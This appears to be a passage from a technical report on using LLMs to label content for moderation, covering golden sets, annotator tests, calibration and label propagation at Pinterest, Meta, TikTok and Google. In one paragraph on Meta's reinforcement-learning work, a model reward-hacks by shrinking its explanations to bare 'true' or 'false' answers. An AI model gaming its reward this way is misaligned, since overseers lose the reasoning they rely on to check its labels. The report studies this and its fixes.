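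The amount of policy in the prompt also affects the labels. Majumdar and colleagues gave models Bluesky's one-line label definitions, then added the principles behind them and the detailed rules. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and improved F-scores by up to 25%. These results are plausible because much of a moderation policy consists of exceptions, and a model given only the definition of "nudity" has no basis for exempting a Renaissance painting.

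### Comparing with gold and revising

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early method for improving such a prompt. Policy experts label a small golden set, and GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same items without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its labels, and clarify the policy wherever its wording caused a disagreement, repeating the cycle until they are satisfied. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours, and suggested that GPT-4's labels could then train a much smaller model. It also warned that GPT-4 might have picked up biases in training, and said people should keep monitoring the results.

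Most of the work is finding out why a silver label differs from the gold label. If the model marked a page that quotes the aspirin advice and then corrects it, and the reason it gave leaves out the correction, the prompt may need to state the exemption more prominently. If the correction appears only in a reader's comment, the policy may not cover the case, and the experts then have to decide what the policy should be. Sometimes the labels differ because the gold label is wrong.

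Majumdar and colleagues studied disagreements between two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, by asking each to cite the rules behind its decisions. The cited rules were more similar when the models chose the same label (rank correlation 0.82) than when they chose different labels (0.58). On posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. A policy team could use these citations to find which clause to review, but not to determine which model was right. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, and their kappa was only 0.27.

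The reasons an LLM gives for a label are also a poor guide to what caused it. Liu and colleagues found that training could produce well-structured explanations that supported the correct label but weren't grounded in the policy. A reason can suggest what to change, but the only way to find out whether the change helps is to label the items again.

A golden set gradually becomes a less reliable test as a team revises its prompt against it. On 200 items, the measured accuracy of a labeller that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about two percentage points, so if a team tries twenty wordings and keeps the best, that wording's score will usually be partly luck. The team can avoid this by revising the prompt on one part of the set and reporting the score on another, unused part. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues use the golden set as a fixed test and set the passing standard in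 advance, such as beating a non-expert reviewer by a given margin. Each release of the set adds items that no earlier prompt was tuned on, and a lower score on these suggests that the content has changed. They also rerun the same model and prompt on an old version of the set, where a changed score suggests a technical fault.

### Pinterest's comparison

Tian and colleagues developed two prompts in this way for the adult-content policy. They designed the "balanced" prompt to perform well overall and the cautious one to produce few false positives. The table compares several labellers with a single non-expert reviewer, in percentage points. The last column is *informedness*, which is recall minus the false-positive rate.

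| Labeller | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers voting | +4.0 | −2.8 | +2.5 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced | +13.5 | +16.5 | −8.2 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5, cautious | −10.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | +9.0 | +20.0 | −10.9 | −11.0 |
| GPT-4o, balanced | +6.6 | +18.9 | −10.8 | −12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | +22.5 | +47.7 | −19.8 | −25.3 |
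| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cautious | +19.5 | +43.5 | −19.0 | −24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, balanced | +22.6 | +57.2 | −23.0 | −34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cautious | +17.3 | +39.9 | −18.1 | −22.6 |

Changing only the prompt moved GPT-5's recall by 24 points and its false-positive rate by 17. With one prompt, it found many more violations than one reviewer but raised many more false alarms. With a more cautious prompt, it missed more violations than the reviewer and raised about as many false alarms. The cautious prompt had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose false-positive rate stayed more than 43 points above the reviewer's, so a team that changes models has to retest its prompts. Only the three reviewers voting together did better than one reviewer on both recall and false positives.

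Tian and colleagues conclude that the LLMs are on a par with a single non-expert. This is fair for GPT-5 with the balanced prompt, whose accuracy was 0.9 points higher than the reviewer's, but it overstates how well the Gemini models did. GPT-5's small lead also depends on the share of violations in the golden set, which the published differences imply is about 58%. If only 1% of items were violations, and the differences in recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, GPT-5's accuracy would be about 16 points lower than the reviewer's. Pinterest's production systems combine several models, so these results don't describe what it runs.

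Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, and they behave differently. On the Bluesky posts that resembled moderated ones, Majumdar and colleagues' figures imply a false-positive rate of about 18% for GPT-5.6 and 11% for Gemini 3.5, which reverses the order in the table. The policies and posts differ too much to say why. At the least, a model family's behavior on one policy is weak evidence of how its next version will behave on another.

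Prompts still affect the balance between recall and precision. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the written rules with ten typical past decisions for each label, GPT-5.6's recall on random posts rose from 0.58 to 0.88 and its precision fell from 0.31 to 0.27. The sample had only 27 unsafe posts, so the rise in recall amounts to about eight more posts caught. Gemini 3.5's results hardly changed. The examples also multiplied the cost of running GPT-5.6 by 32 and that of Gemini 3.5 by 2.7.

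### Training the labeller on expert labels

If no prompt is good enough, a team can fine-tune the model to reproduce gold labels, as Google did with a few hundred pairs of borderline adverts. At Meta, fine-tuning needed far more labels. According to Liu and colleagues, policy makers first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Collecting a few thousand good labels takes several months.

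Liu and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers that it produces itself. For each item, the model writes N answers, and each answer i gets a reward R_i. The method then computes how much better each answer was than the others:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, and four of eight answers are correct, A_i is +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every A_i is zero and the item provides no training signal.

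Liu and colleagues tested this on three unnamed tasks of detecting policy violations in Meta's production data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred expert examples (661 for one task and 200 for another) often matched or beat the same model fine-tuned on tens of thousands. They estimate that reinforcement learning reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of ten or more.

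For one task, they reduced the number of labels further by selecting which items to train on. They had a model answer each of 677 items six times and kept only the 61 on which its answers differed. Training on those 61 gave an F-score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set, which fits the arithmetic above. Their headline figure, a hundredfold reduction in labels, combines this step with the earlier one, but they demonstrated the two on different base models.

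A drawback for high-stakes work is that the selection drops every item the model gets wrong all six times. Some of these items will have bad gold labels, but others will be violations that the model consistently misclassifies, and it can't learn to recognise them from a training set that leaves them out. The team also needs gold labels for all 677 items to find which unanimous answers are wrong. It doesn't need them to find the 61 items with disagreements, so an organisation could run the selection first and pay experts to label only those.

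Results depend on tuning as well as labels. On the same task, increasing the number of answers processed in each training step from 128 to 1,024 raised recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81. A team with few expert labels and little experience tuning such systems might see none of the gain.

Rewarding only the correct label also shortened the explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until the model gave little more than "true" or "false". Liu and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, because the model earned the reward without the reasoning they wanted. They added rewards for the right format, a reasonable length, and reasoning that another LLM judged to follow the policy. On one task, an 8-billion-parameter model had an F-score of 0.61 with these rewards and 0.49 with rewards for accuracy and format alone, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

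### Voting among prompts or models

A cheaper approach is to ask several times, for example with different prompts or models, and take the majority answer. For *ExpGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark covering finance, medicine and law, several LLMs voted on each label, and financial experts then checked the finance part. The experts' kappa with the models was 0.89 for users' prompts and 0.98 for the responses to them. These figures are very high, but they may be inflated if the experts saw the models' labels first, and no medical or legal experts checked the other two parts.

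Voting can't remove errors that all the models share, and models trained on similar text share many. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which is about checking company accounts against reporting standards, points out that weighting votes by confidence lets the most overconfident model dominate the result. Rescaling each model's confidence first can prevent this, but it requires gold labels.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

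Comparing a labeller's answers with gold labels gives a score, but no rule for deciding whether that score is good enough. People also sometimes disagree with the majority label, and how often they do depends on the task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the LLM with the people it would replace. The LLM and at least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.

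The test leaves out one annotator, j, and uses the others as the reference. For each item, it calculates the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the LLM and the share who gave the same label as j. The LLM or j gets a point for having the higher share, and both get one if they tie. The LLM's average score over the items is ρ_LLM, the probability that the LLM does at least as well as j, and j's average score is ρ_j, the probability that j does at least as well as the LLM.

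The LLM then gets a head start, because it is much cheaper than a person. This *cost allowance*, ε, is 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. The LLM beats annotator j if the data show convincingly that

ρ_LLM > ρ_j − ε.

To test this, let d be j's point minus the LLM's point on each item, which is +1, 0 or −1. With n items, and with d̄ and s for the mean and standard deviation of d,

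t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n).

A strongly negative t is evidence that the LLM trails j by less than ε. The procedure is repeated with each annotator left out in turn. Several tests give the LLM several chances to win by luck, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction tightens the standard. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with

(k / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

When the p-values are ranked from smallest to largest, the LLM beats every annotator up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its own limit. The *winning rate* is the share of annotators the LLM beats, and the LLM passes if this rate is at least 0.5.

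Suppose three doctors, A, B and C, and an LLM each label 100 pages as dangerous or harmless. All four agree on 68 pages. On 15, only the LLM differs. On the rest, only one doctor differs: A on 10 pages, B on 5 and C on 2. When the test leaves A out, A wins the 15 pages on which only the LLM differed, the LLM wins the 10 on which only A differed, and the other 75 are ties. So ρ_LLM is 0.85, ρ_A is 0.90 and d̄ is 0.05.

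| Left out | ρ_LLM | ρ_j | d̄ | t (ε = 0.2) | p | Limit | LLM wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.002 | 0.009 | Yes |
| B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.28 | 0.012 | 0.018 | Yes |
| C | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 | −1.78 | 0.039 | 0.027 | No |

The LLM matched the majority on 85% of pages, less often than any of the three doctors, who matched it on 90%, 95% and 98%. It passed because the allowance let it count as beating two of them, a winning rate of 0.67. With an allowance of 0.1, it would have beaten none of them.

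In this example, the 15 pages on which the LLM disagreed with most of the doctors could be the only ones that most of them called dangerous. The LLM would then have called all 100 pages harmless, and a program that never marks anything would produce the same table and pass the same test.

Calderon and colleagues discuss this weakness and found something close to it in their data. Experts had rated the factual consistency of machine-written summaries from 1 to 5, and the majority rating was 5 for 89% of them. Mistral-7B, one of the weaker models tested, passed the test on this aspect because it also gave 5 most of the time. They correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that rare and common classes count equally. In the doctors' example, the weighting raises all three gaps above 0.2, so the program fails. This version is the better test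 of a labeller for rare harms, but it works only if the sample contains enough rare cases. A random sample of 100 pages from a platform where 1% are dangerous has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous pages.

### Who passes

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024: two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, plus Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B. The table shows how many models passed with a plain prompt. Two datasets consist of images, which only four of the models could process.

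| Task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Comparing chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
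| Relations between words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

In total, the models passed 25 of 56 tests. They passed only 2 of the 18 with expert annotators, the situation closest to a golden set, despite the larger allowance. The tasks differ in other ways, so expertise may not fully explain the gap. Better prompts helped, particularly those with four worked examples. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting technique.

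A model can also pass overall but fail on part of the task. On the skin lesions, all the models passed for colour features but performed poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, two of the signs doctors use to recognise melanoma.

Many organisations have only one expert, or one adjudicated label for each item. For these cases, Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant that takes the expert's label as the reference and compares how closely the LLM and non-experts match it. This suits a platform like Pinterest, which often has to choose between an LLM and an ordinary reviewer. The variant can be abused by choosing weak reviewers, who are easy to beat, so its results mean little without a report of who the reviewers were and how well they agreed.

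The original test needs the same people to label every item, which large labelling teams rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the LLM's label. The LLM passes if the replacement lowers agreement by no more than a small margin, by default 10% of the gap between agreement among the human labellers and perfect agreement. About 100 items are often enough.

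The tests covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Picking the best of up to five prompting techniques for each combination raised this to 95, though choosing the technique after seeing the results somewhat overstates how well the models do. A majority vote over three prompts gave 83 passes, a modest improvement over 71. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one technique. No model passed on the hate speech dataset with the step-by-step prompt.

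Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picks good labellers on one dataset of small photographs, because it had independent correct labels. The human annotators were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works on a task with clear answers and strong human agreement. When agreement is very low, even a labeller that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if the annotators' chance-corrected agreement is below 0.2.

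A pass holds only for the sample tested and the people who labelled it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed with the Latinx annotators. The test also can't detect mistakes that the LLM and the people both make. Nor does a pass show how well the LLM will label new kinds of item, such as posts with slang that appeared after the sample was taken, or how well it will label after the policy changes.

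### Why stated confidence needs checking

A labeller that passes will still get some items wrong, and its confidence scores are supposed to show which. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer from the confidence it states when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". A model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

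Word probabilities are misleading when the model reasons before it answers. The reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so the probability of the label is close to 0 or 1 even when the case is doubtful. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled several chains of reasoning and averaged the resulting probabilities. If four attempts at the aspirin page give 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.02, the average is about 0.75, which shows a doubt that no single attempt would show. On one task, averaging four samples raised recall at 90% precision by about five points, and further samples brought no improvement.

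An LLM's stated confidence can also be biased toward its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in answers presented as either their own or a user's. For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and up to 60% when it was presented as their own.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, measured how much this varies between models. They asked 19 LLMs to label texts for 15 tasks, such as detecting misinformation and politeness, and to state their confidence in each label. They then calculated the *expected calibration error*. This sorts the labels into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin b by its number of items:

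ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Zero is perfect. The table gives median results across the tasks for some of the models.

| Model | Calibration error | Labels with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 19% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
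| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

A rule such as "accept every label with a confidence of 0.9 or more" would therefore give very different results with different models. With Fable 5.1, it would accept a fifth of the labels, and about one in twenty of those would be wrong. With Luna, it would accept most of the labels, and more than a third of those would be wrong.

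A model's confidence scores can also be reliable on one task and uninformative on another. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every possible label instead of writing text. On Indian English dialect, where they had expected it to be poorly calibrated, Jev had the lowest error of all 22 models in the main comparison. On recognising empathy, however, it gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 78% of the items and was right on 38% of those, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task. Its confidence was therefore uninformative on that task, and the scores alone were not enough to detect this. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence on a small gold-labelled set for each concept a team wants to measure.

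Gold labels can also help to correct the scores. A common method, *temperature scaling*, divides the log-odds of each confidence score by a constant T, which the team chooses so that the scores fit the gold labels:

log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = (1 / T) × log[p / (1 − p)].

With T = 2, a confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.875. The method keeps the labels in the same order of confidence, so it can correct scores that are consistently too high, but not scores like Jev's on empathy, where the high-confidence labels were hardly better than the rest.

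The gold items used for calibration must also resemble the material on which the labeller will run. The invented platform's labeller had a precision of 96% on a test set rich in dangerous pages but only 31% across the platform, so a score of 0.96 for each page it marks as dangerous would be calibrated on the test set but far too high across the platform.

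## Which items get which kind of label

A labeller that has passed its tests still costs money for each item, so an organisation has to decide which items to use it on. On the invented platform, LLM labels for the 100,000 most popular pages cost $1,000 and cover 80% of views, while labels for all 10 million pages cost $100,000.

### The case for popular pages, and its limits

Suppose dangerous advice is equally common on popular and obscure pages. Then 1,000 of the 100,000 dangerous pages are popular, and they receive 80% of all views of dangerous advice. The labeller finds 900 of them, which receive about 72% of those views. Labelling the obscure pages would cost another $99,000 and find 89,100 more dangerous pages, but these receive only about 18% of the views. Each percentage point of views of dangerous advice costs about $14 to find among the popular pages and $5,500 among the obscure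 ones.

False alarms are also cheaper to correct among popular pages. The labeller marks 2,880 of these pages, including 1,980 that are harmless, and experts could check all 2,880 for $14,400. The same check in the long tail would cost $1.4 million.

This plan leaves up all the dangerous pages in the long tail, which are 99,000 of the 100,000. How much that matters depends on whether dangerous advice really is as common on popular pages as in the long tail. It may be less common on popular pages, because they attract complaints and corrections and because people who post forbidden material may want to avoid attention. If a long-tail page is four times as likely to be dangerous as a popular one, half of all dangerous views are in the long tail.

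Views can also be a poor measure of harm. A page about a rare cancer may have forty readers a month, all of them patients deciding on treatment, and a leaked medical record can cause harm even if only one person reads it. Past views are little help in judging a page posted this morning.

### Ranking by views, risk, harm or uncertainty

An organisation can rank items by more than views. It can use a cheap model's estimate of the probability that an item breaks the policy (a risk score), or put the items with a probability nearest 0.5 first, since those are the ones the model is least sure about. It can also combine views V, probability p and severity S:

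expected harm = V × p × S.

Here are four invented pages, with severity on an arbitrary scale.

| Page | Monthly views | Probability of being dangerous | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's advice on colds | 400,000 | 0.01 | 5 | 20,000 |
| Forum thread on back pain | 10,000 | 0.50 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Vitamin cure for baldness | 5,000 | 0.97 | 1 | 4,850 |
| Aspirin for a toddler's fever | 2,000 | 0.40 | 50 | 40,000 |

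The aspirin page ranks fourth by views, third by probability, second by uncertainty and first by expected harm. A platform that could label only one page would choose the hospital's page if it ranked by views, and the baldness cure if it ranked by risk.

Expected harm is the natural choice for preventing injuries. If a page stays up unless someone labels it, a labeller with sensitivity s prevents about s × V × p × S of harm by checking it. But somebody has to choose the severity figures, and giving the aspirin page a severity of 10 instead of 50 would drop it to third place.

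Ranking items by uncertainty is better suited to improving a model, which is how Krause and Chang used expert labels at Google. It protects readers poorly because it ignores how many people see a page and how the page could harm them.

Only the ranking by views works without the cheap model's score. If that model gives a dangerous page a probability of 0.001, the page goes to the bottom of the other three rankings. A platform needs some random checks to find such pages, whichever ranking it uses.

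Large platforms combine these factors. Meta ranks posts for human review by severity, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. Sharing speed predicts views, so it also works for new posts. Meta adopted this ranking after finding that reviewers who mostly worked through user reports spent too much time on minor or harmless posts. In the UK, Ofcom's *draft consolidated version of u2u code*, which covers services where users share content with each other, recommends similar factors for large or multi-risk services: how many people would encounter an item, how severe the harm could be and how likely the item is to be illegal. The code lets each company decide how to weight them.

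### Filtering by risk, or looking at everything

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a TikTok system that relies on risk scores. A "router" compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples, filters out 97.5% of videos and sends the rest to a multimodal LLM. This takes 1.5% of the computation needed to run the LLM on every video. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system took action on 41% more videos, and precision also rose.

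These results don't show how many violations the router discarded, because all 50,000 videos in the offline test came from the ones it had let through. The researchers acknowledge that the router can miss violations. It could easily miss a new kind of dangerous stunt that resembles nothing in the bank.

A year later, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance, TikTok's creator, reported a model cheap enough to run on every video. In *UNIVID*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to describe videos in words, with attention to possible violations. Smaller models then use the descriptions to flag videos that need a closer look. Describing a million videos costs about $180, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 for GPT-4.1. On ByteDance's own benchmark, the descriptions included 54% of the details that made videos violations, against 55% for Gemini and 36% for GPT-4.1, which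 sometimes refused to describe the video.

In a simulation, the new system reduced missed violations, weighted by views, from 0.255% to 0.146%. Yang and colleagues changed several parts of the system at once, so wider coverage may account for only some of the improvement.

The argument for restricting LLM labels to popular pages depends heavily on what a label costs. At $180 per million items, the hypothetical platform could label all 10 million pages for $1,800, not much more than the $1,000 it would pay to label only the popular pages at the original price. Expert labels remain expensive, so the platform would still have to ration them.

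### Sophos and the long tail of the web

Sophos, a security company, makes filters that employers use to block websites by category, such as gambling or weapons. Its analysts rank domains by how often customers visit them and label the most popular first. Every address under a domain inherits its label, so one decision about a shopping site covers all its product pages. These rules are fast and prevent embarrassing errors, such as blocking a site that a whole company needs.

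Analysts' labels quickly become scarcer as websites become less popular. In *And I Shall Call It Mini-Me GPT*, Sophos's account of the research, Gallagher reports that nearly all of the 100 most visited domains had labels, but that a domain ranked below 5,000 had less than a 50% chance of having one. There are over a billion websites, so analysts can't label them all by hand.

In *Web Content Filtering Through Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2023), Vörös, Bergeron and Berlin fine-tuned an LLM, Google's T5 Large, on 10,000 web addresses that analysts' rules had labelled with 30 categories. They then used T5 to label 10 million addresses that no rule covered, and trained much smaller student classifiers on those labels. The models' input was only the text of each address, not the page's content.

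The table gives accuracy on domains that were absent from the training data. Each small model trained on 10 million labels.

| Model | Parameters | Trained on analysts' labels | Trained on T5's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| eXpose | 3.3 million | 31.5% | 45.0% |
| BERTiny | 4.4 million | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| URLTran | 110 million | 41.6% | 46.8% |
| T5 Large | 770 million | 46.3% (10,000 labels) | n/a |

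BERTiny almost matched T5 with 175 times fewer parameters, which makes it small enough to run inside a firewall. The labels that helped it came from T5, which was wrong on more than half of unfamiliar domains. The analysts' labels were presumably more accurate, but 20% of the training addresses they covered were on google.com and 6% on microsoft.com. T5's labels, by contrast, covered the obscure sites that BERTiny would have to classify. Vörös and colleagues didn't compare T5 and analysts on the same addresses, so the experiment can't show whether the source of the labels or the choice of addresses made the difference.

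A more conventional test would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers tested on later addresses without excluding familiar domains, BERTiny scored almost 98% even when trained only on the analysts' labels. A third of those test addresses were on google.com. A model can do very well on such a test by memorising famous sites, which the rules already cover.

Accuracy of 46% is low for a filter, though some of the errors are arguable. T5 labelled a neurosurgery practice "health", while the analysts had chosen "business". It labelled an Austrian wine shop "shopping", while they had chosen "alcohol", and that difference matters more to an employer who blocks alcohol. Other errors came from misleading addresses, like that of the video game *Praey for the Gods*, which T5 classed as religion, or from addresses that gave no clue to the content, like 857zb6.com, a sports site. According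 to Gallagher, T5 was nearly perfect on gambling and identified more than 60% of alcohol, weapons and pornography sites. A filter built on it could therefore miss up to 40% of the sites in some of the categories that employers most want to block.

Every test domain had a label in Sophos's database, so the true long tail of domains that analysts never reached may be even harder to classify. A current LLM that could read the pages themselves would probably do much better than T5.

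### One label for many adverts

Google's advertising team faced a different kind of long tail, in which many of the items are copies or close variants of each other. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe how they applied an LLM to a policy on sexual content in image adverts:

1. Software gathers suspicious images: those that resemble known violations, come from accounts with past violations or, in some cases, have a high score from an older model.
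2. It removes duplicates, inactive adverts and images that already have labels.
3. It groups similar images into clusters and picks a representative of each.
4. The LLM labels the representatives, using a prompt that policy experts tested on a small labelled set.
5. The software copies each label to similar images, including near-duplicates that arrive later.
6. All the labelled images help to select suspicious images for the next round.

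The LLM reviewed about 400,000 of the 400 million images collected over 30 days. Copying its labels then doubled the number of adverts marked as violations. The whole process found roughly twice as many violations as an older model without an LLM, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of image adverts that violated this policy.

Most of the thousandfold saving came from images that the LLM never reviewed, either because they were duplicates or because nothing had made them look suspicious. If copying only doubled the number of marked adverts, each violation that the LLM found led to about one more, not a thousand. The doubled recall is relative to the older model. Nobody labelled a random sample of the 400 million, so the share of all violations that the system found is unknown.

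Google's later work added more tiers. In *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), experts and an LLM wrote short descriptions of what a policy forbids and allows. A model compares each image with these descriptions. The system decides clear matches automatically and sends unclear ones to an LLM, then to people if the LLM's confidence is low. It again copies violation labels to similar images.

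On tobacco adverts, the new method had a precision of 91%, against 89% for an existing classifier. Of the violations found by either method, the new one found 63% and the existing one found 48%, which implies that only about 12% were found by both. With so little overlap, the two methods probably missed many violations, unless they specialise in different kinds of image.

Wallace, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, moved from labelling images to labelling whole advertisers. They note that dishonest advertisers submit many similar adverts, hoping that inconsistent enforcement will let some through. Copying one label to all near-duplicates prevents this inconsistency, but a single wrong "harmless" label then lets the entire batch through. A wrong label on an advertiser could affect everything it publishes.

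### How a wrong label spreads

Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 adverts with the same true label, and the LLM labels 95% of adverts correctly. If it labelled all 1,000 separately and made its errors independently, about 50 would be wrong. If it labels one representative advert and that label is applied to the whole cluster, there is a 95% chance that none are wrong and a 5% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is still 50, but a single error can now remove an advertiser's whole campaign. The difference between the two methods is smaller for near-identical adverts, because an LLM that misreads one copy will probably misread most of the others.

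Mixed clusters are a bigger problem, since copying creates errors there even when the LLM is right about the representative. Let a be the LLM's accuracy and m the chance that two random adverts in the cluster have the same true label. If there are only two labels and the LLM is equally accurate on both, the accuracy of the copied labels is

a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m).

If 90% of the adverts are harmless and 10% are violations, the chance m that two random adverts share a true label is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the representative's label is right with probability a = 0.95, the copied labels are right only 79% of the time. Rare violations are mislabelled most often. In a cluster of 1,000 adverts with 10 violations, a random representative is harmless 99% of the time, and copying its correct label to the rest of the cluster misses all 10 violations.

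Clusters that group items by general similarity can be very mixed. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) examined clusters in five collections of linked documents, such as research papers. On average, the largest true category made up 63% to 80% of a cluster. The most common LLM label in a cluster matched its largest true category in only 75% to 88% of clusters, depending on the collection. Google's near-duplicates should be much more uniform, but if a team loosens its similarity threshold to save money, its clusters will become more like the ones in this study.

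Newer methods check a cluster before copying labels within it. In *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026), the LLM labels several items from each cluster. The rest of the cluster gets a copied label only if the share of positive answers is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. The LLM eventually labels the items in doubtful clusters directly. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) splits each mixed cluster in two and repeats the check. If some clusters are still mixed when the budget for this stage runs out, the method stops relying on copied labels and instead trains a small model on the LLM's answers.

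Both methods work well on clusters split evenly between two kinds of item, but much less well when violations are rare. If 1% of a cluster breaks the policy, a sample of 20 contains no violations about 82% of the time, and the whole cluster passes as harmless.

A case at Meta shows how long one wrong label can last. Meta keeps banks of forbidden images and can automatically remove posts that match them. A human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating someone. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the bank then caused mass removals of the cartoon, including a post that had been up for 16 months. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the image stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. Although the original label came from a human, the copying worked much as it does with an LLM.

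Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes remedies that would also suit silver labels. An "appeals circuit breaker" suspends a cluster after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total. People can then review the cluster again. Reviewers can put an image they have cleared in an "ignore" bank to prevent further removals. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, saying the figures could confuse people without context.

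Appeals correct only wrongful removals. People complain when a platform removes their harmless cartoon, but an advertiser whose forbidden advert gets through has an incentive not to report it. A team therefore has to recheck some of the copied labels itself to find wrong "harmless" labels, and it makes sense to start with the largest clusters.

### Are silver labels worse on obscure items?

Extending silver labels to the long tail is less useful than the price suggests if the LLM is less accurate on unpopular items. In *Content-Based Classification of URL Domains By Large Language Models* (2026), Cantijoch, Gaughan and colleagues tested nine LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 4,516 domains that 599 people in the UK had visited on their phones. The models sorted the domains into 17 categories without being given definitions or examples. They averaged 71% accuracy on 200 random domains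 that a person had labelled, and were significantly more accurate on the more popular sites.

One likely reason is that LLMs' training data contains a lot about well-known sites and almost nothing about a village garage. The human labels could also have been less reliable for obscure sites, particularly since the visits took place in 2020 and some of those sites may have closed or changed.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a more complicated pattern. Pinterest's search team fine-tuned a language model on 2.6 million human labels to rate how well a result fits a search, from 1 to 5. Its rating matched the human one exactly 73.7% of the time and was within one point 91.7% of the time. The team then combined the ratings for each search into a score with a maximum of 1, and compared the scores from model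 labels with those from human labels. These are the US results.

| Popularity of search | Rank correlation | Average error | Range of the middle 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.67 | 0.007 | −0.020 to 0.043 |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.008 | −0.036 to 0.057 |
| Rare | 0.78 | −0.002 | −0.073 to 0.063 |
| Fewer than 10 searches | 0.80 | 0.004 | −0.068 to 0.075 |

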